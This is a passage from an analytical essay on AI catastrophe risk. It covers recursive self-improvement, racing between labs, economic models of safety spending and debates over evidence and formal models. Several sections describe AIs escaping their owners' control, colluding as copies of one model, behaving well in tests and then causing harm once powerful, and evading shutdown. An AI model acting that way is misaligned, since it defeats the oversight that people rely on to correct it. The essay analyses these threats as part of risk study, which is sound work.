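### When AI research feeds on itself

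A company would be most likely to gain a decisive lead through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive self-improvement can involve people, AI agents and automated tests, rather than one program rewriting its own code, as long as each improvement adds to the capacity for making more.

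But new ideas become harder to find. For progress to accelerate without more staff or chips, each gain in research ability must more than offset that growing difficulty. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about whether it would, and Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure whether it does.

They start with an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so developers need a third as much computing power to train an equally good model. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year. This suggests that research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same pace.

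If staff and chips stay fixed, better AI has to supply the extra effort. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch index by about 4.5 points. Each point must therefore make research about 15% more productive, since

1.15^4.5 ≈ 1.9,

which is close to the doubling required.

The best available estimate is that each point a model gains makes engineers about 9% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers recently estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 1.09^16. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds only about 50% to research effort, so progress would slow if companies stopped adding people and chips.

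Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, partly because a researcher who works faster may still have to wait for experiments to run. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. If productivity doubled over the same 16 points, the gain would be only about 4% per point.

There is also evidence that the loop is getting stronger. In July 2026 OpenAI said the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 15% threshold could also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency improves tenfold each year. If that is right and nothing else in the calculation changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough for progress to accelerate by itself. Their conclusion that this is not yet happening is reasonable, but it could easily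 be wrong.

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. Even if the ratings are accurate, they do not measure how much faster the research went. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise warns that greater participation by AI does not demonstrate sustained self-improvement.

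An acceleration might also be short. If a piece of software already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed, AI can at most double that speed. Some better algorithms help mainly in very large models, so a company might need more chips to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may accelerate in mathematics and coding well before messier work, because the answers are easier to check. That would limit the effect on the economy, but AI could still get much better at hacking, which is a kind of coding.

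In August 2025 METR asked forecasters whether effective compute, which combines computing power and efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

### What a four-month lead is worth

If progress did accelerate, being a few months ahead would matter much more. Suppose capability, measured for instance by how much research a company's AI can do in a day, doubles every *d* months. A company that is *m* months ahead then has

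2^(*m*/*d*)

times its rival's capability.

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a 4-month lead | Advantage from a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

The gap between two companies can stay at four months while the leader becomes vastly more powerful. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could lead to large differences in power in this way. This is more pressing given Hanson's own forecast in *AI Risk Again* that an economy dominated by AI may double every few months or faster.

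One reply is that copying would speed up too. If the doubling time fell from a year to a month and the lag fell from four months to ten days, the leader's advantage would still be a factor of only 1.26. AI could help a follower reproduce a rival's software, but it would help less with connecting a data centre to the power grid. A company whose AI did most of its research would also have fewer employees who could leave for a rival. It might stop selling its best model as well, but it would then lose the revenue it needed to buy chips.

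Even a sixteenfold advantage over one rival may not be decisive, because 20 such rivals would together have more capability than the leader. The scenario Hanson rejects requires an AI more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He is probably right that an obscure project is very unlikely to build one. But his argument is about a project that starts out tiny. A company with a plan like OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project starts with a much larger share of the world's computing power, so it would need a much smaller leap.

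### Catastrophe without a winner

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that even if no AI ever got far ahead of the others, AIs as a group could still leave humans far behind, and that AIs that did not care about people would easily agree to cut them out. Hanson answered, as he does about property, that AIs would be reluctant to undermine institutions they also rely on.

Hanson expects some AIs to escape their owners' control. In *AI Risk Again* he compares this to a coup and argues that people as a whole would be fine if each AI venture were only a small part of the world. Whether he is right depends on how many AIs have to fail before the harm becomes catastrophic.

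If three companies each had an AI with a 5% chance of turning against people, and those chances were independent, the chance that all three would turn would be one in 8,000. But the chance that at least one would turn would be 14%, nearly three times the risk from a single AI. Competition therefore reduces the risk of a takeover that needs every AI to take part, but increases the risk of a disaster that needs only one, such as the release of an engineered virus.

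The chances may not be independent. A company can run millions of copies of one model, and every copy has the same flaws. Rival companies also train on much of the same text and copy each other's methods. If all three AIs shared the same flaw, the chance that all of them turned would be 5%, not one in 8,000. Copying between companies stops any of them from getting far ahead, but it also makes their AIs more likely to fail in the same way.

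AIs might also cooperate deliberately. Economists have good reason to think collusion is fragile, since each member of a cartel can profit by secretly undercutting the others. The same incentive may stop AIs with different goals from colluding, but copies of a single model with the same goal would have much less reason to betray one another.

### Racing and safety

A company with a long lead can use some of that time for safety work and still stay ahead. When the median model leads for only seven weeks, a company that delays its next model by six weeks may well lose the lead. Close competition makes a decisive advantage less likely, but it can also make each company less careful.

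Companies may hurry even if they care only about avoiding catastrophe. Suppose that two companies are competing to build the first AGI, and only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Each company correctly believes that its own AI would have a 2% chance of causing one if the company works carefully and a 4% chance if it hurries. But each wrongly believes that its rival's AI would have a 10% chance either way. The companies are equally likely to win if they work at the same speed, and if only one hurries, it has a 90% chance of winning. Each company would then estimate the total risk as follows.

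| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| We are careful | 6% | 9.2% |
| We hurry | 4.6% | 7% |

Whatever the rival does, hurrying seems safer. Both companies hurry, neither gains an advantage, and the true risk doubles from 2% to 4%.

In this example, better information would solve the problem. If each company knew that its rival's AI was as safe as its own, both would do better by being careful, which is a reason to let outsiders inspect both. Companies that care mainly about profit need a different remedy. In 2008 Hanson suggested that developers worried about falling behind could exchange shares, so that the loser of the race would still receive part of the winnings. Competition authorities might object, since companies that own much of each other also have less reason to compete on price.

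Governments would find it harder to reassure one another in these ways. Shulman (2011) thinks history offers little evidence on whether political and military leaders would delay gaining a decisive military advantage to avoid a greater risk of global catastrophe. He also warns that an AI could behave well in testing while it is weak, then cause great harm once it is powerful. Leaders in a hurry could mistake good test results for proof of safety.

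### Defence by rival AIs

The best argument for having many AIs is that some of them can defend people against the others. Smith relies on this defence when he hopes people could repair sabotaged farm software, but he concedes in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that the AIs might collude, or that a rogue AI might lock people out before they could use another.

Defenders also need a model about as capable as the attacker's and permission to use it. Hugging Face lacked that permission for the best American models in July. If the attacker is a person with a downloaded model, open models' lag behind closed ones helps the defenders. If that lag is four months, companies have about that long to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before anyone can download an equally capable one. A shorter lag would make it harder for one company to dominate, but would give defenders less time.

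Four months may be enough to repair much software, though not all of it, because many organizations install updates late or never. Protecting people from a new disease usually takes much longer. Scientists designed one of the first Covid-19 vaccines within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but trials and manufacturing delayed mass vaccination in Britain and the United States until December. A friendly AI could shorten the design stage by only a few days, so it would have to speed up trials and manufacturing to make much difference.

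## What economics says about small chances of enormous loss

Economists have a standard way of working out how much people should pay to reduce a small chance of death through measures such as vaccine trials, secure laboratories and safety research. When they apply it to AI, the result can justify spending on a scale that few governments have considered.

### What a 1% risk of death is worth

The value of a statistical life is the sum people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. If workers each give up $10,000 in pay to avoid a one in 1,000 chance of dying, the value is $10,000 / 0.001, or $10 million. Governments can use this value to compare, say, a crash barrier with a cancer-screening programme, though it does not put a price on any particular person. American agencies use figures of about $10 million.

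Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same $10 million figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000, to each American. This is more than a year's output per person, about $85,000, but people could pay it over many years, since they are buying the rest of their lives. The calculation ignores future generations. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

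The $100,000 would have to buy complete safety, which nobody can offer. For a partial reduction in risk, the spending is worthwhile if

cost per person < $10 million × reduction in the chance of death.

Spending 0.1% of American GDP for one year would cost about $29 billion, or $85 a person, and would be worthwhile if it reduced a 1% risk by at least 0.00085 percentage points. Spending 1% of GDP every year for a decade would cost about $8,500 a person, so it would have to reduce the risk by 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of the original 1%.

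### From a life to a share of GDP

To find the best amount, Jones asks when another dollar of safety stops being worth the consumption people give up for it. At that point

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*.

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, about 180 for an American. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a 1% risk and an η of 0.01, which Jones considers a plausible minimum, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend at least about 1.8% of GDP.

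Jones's fuller model assumes that the danger lasts ten years, that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. This falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also give some weight to one future generation. He then ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1%, although it was zero in a third of the simulations.

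These large figures fail the simple test above. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. In the model, it reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones's March 2025 draft seems to include the cost of only one of the ten years. With all ten included, the optimal spending in the same model is zero for a 1% risk, but 8.3% of GDP a year for a 5% risk, and about 5% for a 1% risk if people value one future generation as Jones describes.

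Standard economic tools can therefore still justify very heavy spending, but only for someone who thinks the risk is larger, expects safety spending to achieve more, or cares about people not yet born. The median AI researcher surveyed in 2023 put the risk at 5%, although that estimate was not limited to the next ten years.

How much weight future people get depends partly on discounting. Economists often discount future income by 3 to 5% a year. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, points out that applying a 5% rate to lives would make Christopher Columbus's life worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today.

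### Lashkari's doubts

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the paper as "admirably bold" in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He urged economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data, but he doubted the comparison with Covid-19. The pandemic was visibly killing people, and economists could measure what the response cost. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what the money would buy.

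Lashkari also questioned the survey of AI researchers, since people tend to misjudge small probabilities and their answers depend on how a question is worded. Most proposals for making AI safer would also change how companies develop it, so a government can't easily choose a safety budget separately from the pace of AI progress. A safety budget of 15.8% of GDP would have been roughly 16 times total AI investment, which Lashkari put at about 1% of American GDP.

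He also asked about catastrophes that kill nobody, such as a permanent concentration of political power. Economists cannot price these with the value of a statistical life, so the calculation leaves out the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by contrast, objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and does not examine its incentives.

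### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × *v* < *g*,

where δ is the yearly risk, *g* is growth, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an American today, *v* is about 6. The risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. If the yearly risk were 2%, the cost would be 12%, and people should stop at once. Jones calls both risks "completely made up".

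As people get richer, *v* rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them while staying alive matters as much as ever. Economists use a number, γ, to measure how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. In that case, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

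Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth justifies little risk when γ is 2. If being dead is worth 0 and a year at today's consumption is worth 6, a year of infinite consumption is worth only 7. To go from 6 to 7, people should accept at most a one in seven chance of death. Since they would also get richer without AI, the limit is half that, about 7%.

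Longer life changes the answer because extra years do not lose their value in the same way. In the model, halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. A person who valued every year equally would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death in exchange for doubling their life expectancy. The figures in the last column are lower for γ of 2 or 3 because Jones discounts later years.

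This is the best economic argument for taking a large risk, but it depends on AI extending life and on there being no safer way to get the same medicine. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until AI is safer. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people would consider extinction much worse. His reasoning also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because they gain more from extra consumption.

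Growiec and Prettner reach much more cautious conclusions with a similar model that leaves out gains in lifespan. They assume growth of 30% a year after an AI takeover and a discount rate of 3%. The largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is then about 45% when γ is 1, but only 0.28% when it is 1.5 and about 0.001% when it is 2.

Much of the difference comes from how highly they value life. Judging from their results, they value a year of life at about 430 years of consumption when γ is 1.5, whereas Jones values it at six. With Jones's value and their other assumptions, the acceptable risk would be about 16%. The tiny risks they find acceptable are therefore weak evidence that people should refuse almost any gamble on AI. But their results, like Jones's, show that the promise of enormous wealth can't by itself justify a large risk unless extra wealth keeps its value unusually well.

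### Weitzman's dismal theorem

These calculations put a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, showed what can happen without one. Let *C* be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and β the weight people give to the future. The amount of consumption they should give up today for one more guaranteed unit in the future is

*M* = β × E[*C*^(−γ)],

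where E means the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. In a catastrophe *C* is close to zero, so *C*^(−γ) is enormous. If very bad outcomes become less likely too slowly as they get worse, *M* is infinite. A probability distribution like this has a "fat tail".

Suppose consumption has a one in ten chance of falling to a tenth of today's level, a one in 100 chance of falling to a hundredth, and so on. Each step is a tenth as likely as the one before, but if γ is 2, an extra unit of consumption is 100 times as valuable. Each step therefore adds ten times as much as the last to the average value of an extra unit, and that average has no limit.

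Weitzman argued that fat tails arise naturally when people have too little evidence to know how widely outcomes can vary. To keep *M* finite, he limited the possible loss with a number, λ, that works like a value of statistical life for civilization as a whole. His "dismal theorem" is that

*M* → ∞ as λ → ∞.

The recommended sacrifice therefore depends on λ, which nobody knows how to measure.

William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of extra consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thought the second condition unrealistic because it implies that society should pay an unlimited amount to avoid even a minute chance of losing all consumption, and people do not behave this way about asteroids or any other risk.

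Nordhaus's criticism has little effect on the case for spending on AI safety because, as Leigh notes, Jones's result does not rely on the dismal theorem. Jones gives death a finite cost, so the best amount to spend can be zero in his calculation, which would be impossible if the loss were infinite.

### Several catastrophes at once

AI is one of several possible catastrophes, along with nuclear war and natural pandemics. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that governments can make serious mistakes by assessing each one separately. Even if preventing each catastrophe is worth its cost on its own, preventing all of them may not be. A society that would give up 40% of its consumption to avoid any one of three disasters cannot give up 120% to avoid all three. Once it has paid to prevent the first, it is poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts more.

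Assessing projects separately can also make prevention look less worthwhile than it is. Suppose humanity faces two independent dangers, each with a 50% chance of killing everyone, so it has a 25% chance of surviving both. Removing one danger raises the chance of survival by 25 percentage points, while removing both raises it by 75. If removing each danger costs as much as a 30-point gain in survival is worth, neither project is worthwhile alone, but doing both is.

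When the risks are around 1%, this second effect is tiny, and a government considering spending $29 billion can ignore it. The competition for money matters more if economists recommend spending 8% of GDP on AI and similar sums on engineered pandemics.

### Can an invented probability justify anything?

In a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to cause an unimaginable disaster unless you hand over your wallet. You don't believe him, but if the threatened disaster is bad enough, even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to justify paying. Critics worry that arguments about AI catastrophe work the same way.

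The argument has limits if only living people count. At $10 million a life, avoiding a one in a billion chance of death is worth one cent to each person, or about $3.4 million to the United States. That might pay for some research, but it could not justify halting an industry. In his 2025 paper, Jones finds that the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is 0.1%. With all ten years of spending counted, the best amount in his baseline model is zero for any risk below about 2.4%.

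The worry is more serious when the argument relies on future people. Leigh cites an estimate that there could be a billion billion of them for every person who has ever lived. If each counts as much as someone alive today, even a one in a billion chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of everyone now living. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd can still accept the case for protecting people who already exist.

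A different worry is that nobody knows the probability well enough to use it. Lashkari mentions one possible response, ambiguity aversion, which means choosing the policy that does best under the worst credible estimate. If credible estimates run from 0 to 5%, an ambiguity-averse government would plan for 5%. But this gives great influence to whoever decides which estimates are credible, so it is still necessary to ask where the estimates come from. Assuming zero risk does not avoid the problem either, since zero is also an estimate.

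### Why markets and governments spend too little

Leigh expects societies to underinvest in preventing extinction even when prevention is worth the cost. People not yet born have the most to lose, but they can't vote, buy insurance or sue. AI companies profit from making their systems more capable, while much of the benefit of making them safer goes to everyone else, including their rivals.

Countries also have a reason to let others pay. Australia has about 0.3% of the world's people. If a safety programme cost $1 billion and was worth $100 billion to the world, Australians' share of the benefit would be about $300 million, so Australia would not pay for it alone. This incentive explains less about the United States, because Jones counts only American lives, and saving them can still justify a great deal of spending.

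Politicians have little reason to work on preventing a catastrophe because, if they succeed, it looks as if nothing happened. Leigh's best evidence is that many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020, despite warnings from SARS, MERS and Ebola. Human extinction is even harder to plan for than a pandemic because there are no past cases from which to estimate its frequency, as insurers do for house fires.

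In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) present a model in which a greater threat of human extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. People who think humanity may soon die out have less reason to make sacrifices for the future, including paying to prevent extinction.

Leigh wants governments to ask how a new technology affects the chance of extinction, as well as how it affects growth and employment. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. A tax would make companies pay for some of the risk they impose on others, but a tax on all chips would fall as heavily on harmless uses as on dangerous ones.

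### Why commentators rarely do the sums

Economists who write about AI rarely make these calculations, and no one seems to have surveyed them about why. Some may think the probability is too low. Growiec and Prettner quote superforecasters' estimate of the risk from AI as 0.38%. If that covers the period to 2100 and is spread evenly, it comes to about 0.05% a decade, and at that level of risk the optimal spending in Jones's model is zero. Someone who accepts that estimate can worry about other things without being inconsistent.

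It is harder to justify being unconcerned about the risk while claiming not to know how large it is. Growiec and Prettner use a phrase close to Tyler Cowen's "radical agnosticism" to describe a person who gives even odds on each of four questions: whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals conflict with ours from the start, and, if they do not, whether it later goes wrong and cannot be corrected. That person should put the chance of doom at 19%. Few other ways of being agnostic lead to a number near zero.

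Habit may also play a part. Leigh thinks economists are much more comfortable with small changes and familiar risks than with unlikely events of enormous scale. Jones writes that the question of how much to spend on AI safety seemed to him too open-ended for standard economics until Covid-19 gave him a way to approach it. But the value of a statistical life is a tool for analysing small changes, so this habit should not stop economists from asking whether the next $29 billion would be well spent.

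The remaining possibility is that commentators doubt the money would help. This is a strong objection to spending 8% of GDP, because nobody has a list of projects that could use that much, but a much weaker objection to spending 0.1% for a year. Someone who accepts a 1% risk but opposes the smaller amount has to believe that spending $29 billion on research, inspections and security would reduce the risk by less than one part in 1,200.

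## Demands for a track record and a formal model

An economist may reasonably ask for evidence that a risk is real before anyone spends $29 billion to reduce it. Tyler Cowen has asked for a formal model of how AI would cause a catastrophe. Other sceptics want a track record, because people have confidently predicted many disasters that never happened.

### Cowen's request

On the podcast EconTalk in 2023, Cowen said he had asked many well-informed people for "any actual mathematical model of this process". As far as he could tell, after 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done" (quoted in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*). He said researchers had published many models of Covid-19 and climate change, so anyone could examine the assumptions and test them against data. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) reposts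 the episode's summary, which also gives a political reason for caution, that worried people are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state to reduce an uncertain risk.

Cowen had already described part of the model he wanted in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans* (2023), a reply to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks had argued that natural selection probably favours AIs over humans, and put the chance of doom above 80%. Cowen wrote that a model should include two basic facts. People keep and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs will at first evolve to please people. People can also offer AIs contracts, and if AIs do not mind risk, the right contract might make them do exactly what people want.

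The second point rests on standard theory. A shop owner can rent her shop to a salesman for a fixed sum and let him keep the takings. He then gains or loses every dollar that depends on his effort, so he works as hard as she would want. But this works only if he can pay for any losses, and no AI could compensate people for a catastrophe.

Cowen's first point could fail because people can select only for behaviour they can see. One reader who took up his challenge built a simple model in which AIs at first become better aligned with human aims, then rapidly become less aligned once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The reader considered the model too simple to be strong evidence, and reported that Cowen agreed.

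*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress by a group of forecasters, included a model of how soon such progress might happen. A physicist who blogs as titotal found that the model gave a probability of about 40% to a curve that must reach infinity within a couple of years, however weak AI is at the start. A simple alternative curve fitted the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. In *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (Marginal Revolution, June 2025), Cowen took this as support for his view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling".

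The episode shows why a published model is useful, since nobody could have found such an error in a hunch. But the model was about when AI would become very capable, not whether it would kill anyone. The criticism also came from a blogger, not a journal's reviewers. One of the forecasters checked the criticism for factual errors and promised several changes.

### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

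Economists often cite *The Population Bomb* as a failed alarm. In this 1968 book, the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned that the population would outgrow its supply of food and resources. The economist Julian Simon disagreed. He expected shortages to raise prices for a while, which would lead people to use less, recycle, search for new supplies and invent substitutes, until prices were lower than before the shortage.

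In 1980 Ehrlich and Simon bet on the prices of five metals. Ehrlich chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the metals cost more ten years later, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The result depended heavily on the starting year. *Luck or Skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski 2009) repeated the bet for each of the 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61% of them, and the 1980s were among his 15 worst periods. *Luck or Insight* extended the data to 2019 and measured prices by how long a blue-collar worker had to work to buy the metals. By that measure, Simon would have won 54% of the time, or 70% excluding years when the United States was at war, since war would have cancelled the original bet.

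Simon was still closer to the truth about scarcity. Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* reports data scientist Hannah Ritchie's finding that prices of the five metals were not much different in 2022 than in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel. So Ehrlich could have won most of the ten-year bets and still been wrong about the metals running out.

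Pessimists have won bets too. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, writes that the climate scientist James Hansen won $100 in a bet because 1990 was the hottest year on record. Ehrlich later offered Simon a second bet, on whether 15 trends would get worse, including carbon dioxide levels and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused, and would have lost on 11 of them. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* presents an analysis in which Simon would have easily won a bet on human welfare instead, since life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004.

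These cases are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, including Hendrycks's 80% estimate. They are less useful for judging AI, because Simon's optimism relied on scarce metal becoming expensive, which rewards people for finding more. A dangerous flaw in an AI system could do harm without first raising any price. Cowen has also challenged worried people to bet on market prices, but only the optimist could collect on a bet about extinction itself.

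### What a safe record can show

Suppose people run a new kind of AI system ten times and nothing terrible happens. If each trial has the same chance *p* of disaster, and the trials are independent, the chance of ten safe trials is (1 − *p*)^10. By the usual 95% standard, the record rules out any value of *p* that would have made it less than 5% likely. The limit is therefore where

(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05,

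which gives a *p* of about 26%.

| Trials without a disaster | Highest risk per trial still consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* considers the argument that humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming. Even if each counts as a trial, that record is consistent with a 3% risk per invention, three times the risk that Charles Jones uses to justify spending on AI safety. The essay also offers a rival list of about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which died out each time. Someone who prefers one list to the other has to explain why AI belongs on it. The claim that nobody can predict what AI will do doesn't show that it will be fine, because complete ignorance is no more a reason for confidence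 than for alarm.

The calculation also assumes that future trials resemble past ones, and economists have their own warning about this. In the 1960s many believed that governments could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation, because the two had moved in opposite directions in the past. Suppose, for example, that

unemployment = 6% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

If people expect 2% inflation and get 4%, unemployment falls from 6% to 5%. Once they expect 4%, unemployment returns to 6%, but inflation stays at 4%. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued more generally that a relationship estimated under one policy can break down under another, because people change their behaviour. This is now called the Lucas critique.

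An AI system that can recognize a test might also behave differently once the test is over, so a link between test results and safety that held for weaker systems may fail for stronger ones. The Lucas critique applies to alarming forecasts as well, since a projection based on past AI progress can fail if companies respond to danger by slowing down. Lucas wanted economists to model people's underlying aims, which should change less than their behaviour. That supports Cowen's request for a model of incentives, but nobody knows what aims future AI systems will have.

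Extinction poses a further problem because nobody survives to record it. Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets all invent the same dangerous technology. If it has a 1% chance of killing everyone on a planet, about 990 planets will still have historians afterwards, and if the chance is 50%, about 500 will. Every historian will find that the technology has never killed everyone on his planet, so his planet's records will look the same in both cases. Philosophers disagree about how much he should infer from being alive.

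### Models with judgement built in

Cowen's claim that there was no model was already doubtful in 2023, depending on what he meant by "model". The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's original estimate |
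|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and has advanced abilities | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
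| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the inputs are his own judgements. If both of the 40% figures were 70%, the total would be 16%, and if both were 10%, it would be 0.3%. One reader of Cowen's challenge also objected that a chain in which every step must happen may not suit AI risk. A disaster can happen in other ways, such as misuse by a terrorist, and a full estimate would have to include those.

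Cowen apparently has few doubts about the first step in Carlsmith's argument. According to the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, he and hundreds of economists, AI researchers and others signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. His disagreement with Carlsmith is therefore mostly about what powerful AI would do. He also distrusts long chains of reasoning in general, and mocks "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories". But a long argument can be more cautious than a short one, because each uncertain step in Carlsmith's lowers his estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

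*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen and a co-author, 2026) describes four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific barriers might prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity needs only one of these to work. If each had a 50% chance of failing if the ones before it had failed, the chance of doom would be 6%. At 90% each, it would be 66%. Users of the framework still have to choose the percentages.

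Economists and other scholars have since written more models of the kind Cowen asked for, including Jones's calculations of how much risk to accept and Salib and Goldstein's game between humans and AIs. These models show what follows from assumed aims, powers and risks, but most do not estimate how likely those aims or risks are.

Some parts of the problem are easier to measure. In *Tyler Cowen's challenge*, a reader offered $300 for a model of how much an AI improves when it invests more in improving itself. He contrasted two kinds of loop. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines supply the material for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until the ore runs out. A compiler, a program that turns code into runnable software, can make itself more efficient, but the gains soon become tiny. Cunningham and colleagues try to find out which loop AI resembles by estimating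 whether AI research can accelerate itself.

Other parts may never fit a model that anyone can test in advance. Another reader asked what data could have warned ground sloths, ten million years ago, about the descendants of chimpanzees. The two lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee in a fight. Governments face a milder version of this difficulty when they try to predict war. Nobody has a reliable equation for whether China will invade Taiwan, so officials use war games and expert judgement.

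### Evidence available before a disaster

Developers can test whether a system has dangerous abilities before they release it. In his 2023 essay *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner suggested that independent auditors check whether a model can help build biological weapons, or can copy itself and survive on the internet despite attempts to shut it down. Such a test can show that a model has an ability, but it is weaker evidence that the model lacks one, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out.

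Near misses can also help people estimate risk. Aschenbrenner recalls that in the early Cold War stray geese nearly triggered nuclear warning systems. If five incidents a year come close to disaster, and one in 50 such incidents would end in disaster, the yearly risk is about 10%. People can count the incidents but have to estimate the fraction that would end in disaster. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that AI agents can get out of a test, but it provides little basis for estimating how often an escape would become a catastrophe.

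Forecasters' records are another source of evidence. Aschenbrenner points out that many of the people who correctly predicted fast AI progress, including Anthropic's founders, also worry about controlling it, whereas Cowen had said a year earlier that such forecasts made his head hurt. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating AI progress. These records are a good reason to expect dangerous abilities sooner than the median forecast implies, but a weaker reason to trust the people who predicted fast progress about extinction. Someone can correctly predict how fast AI improves and still be wrong about what it will do.

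None of this evidence is likely to be conclusive before governments and companies have to act, a problem the *International AI Safety Report* calls an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for proof, the harm may arrive before they are ready. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* similarly complains that titotal held the forecasters to the standards of physics, although people cannot postpone their decisions until a model meets those standards.

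### The burden of proof

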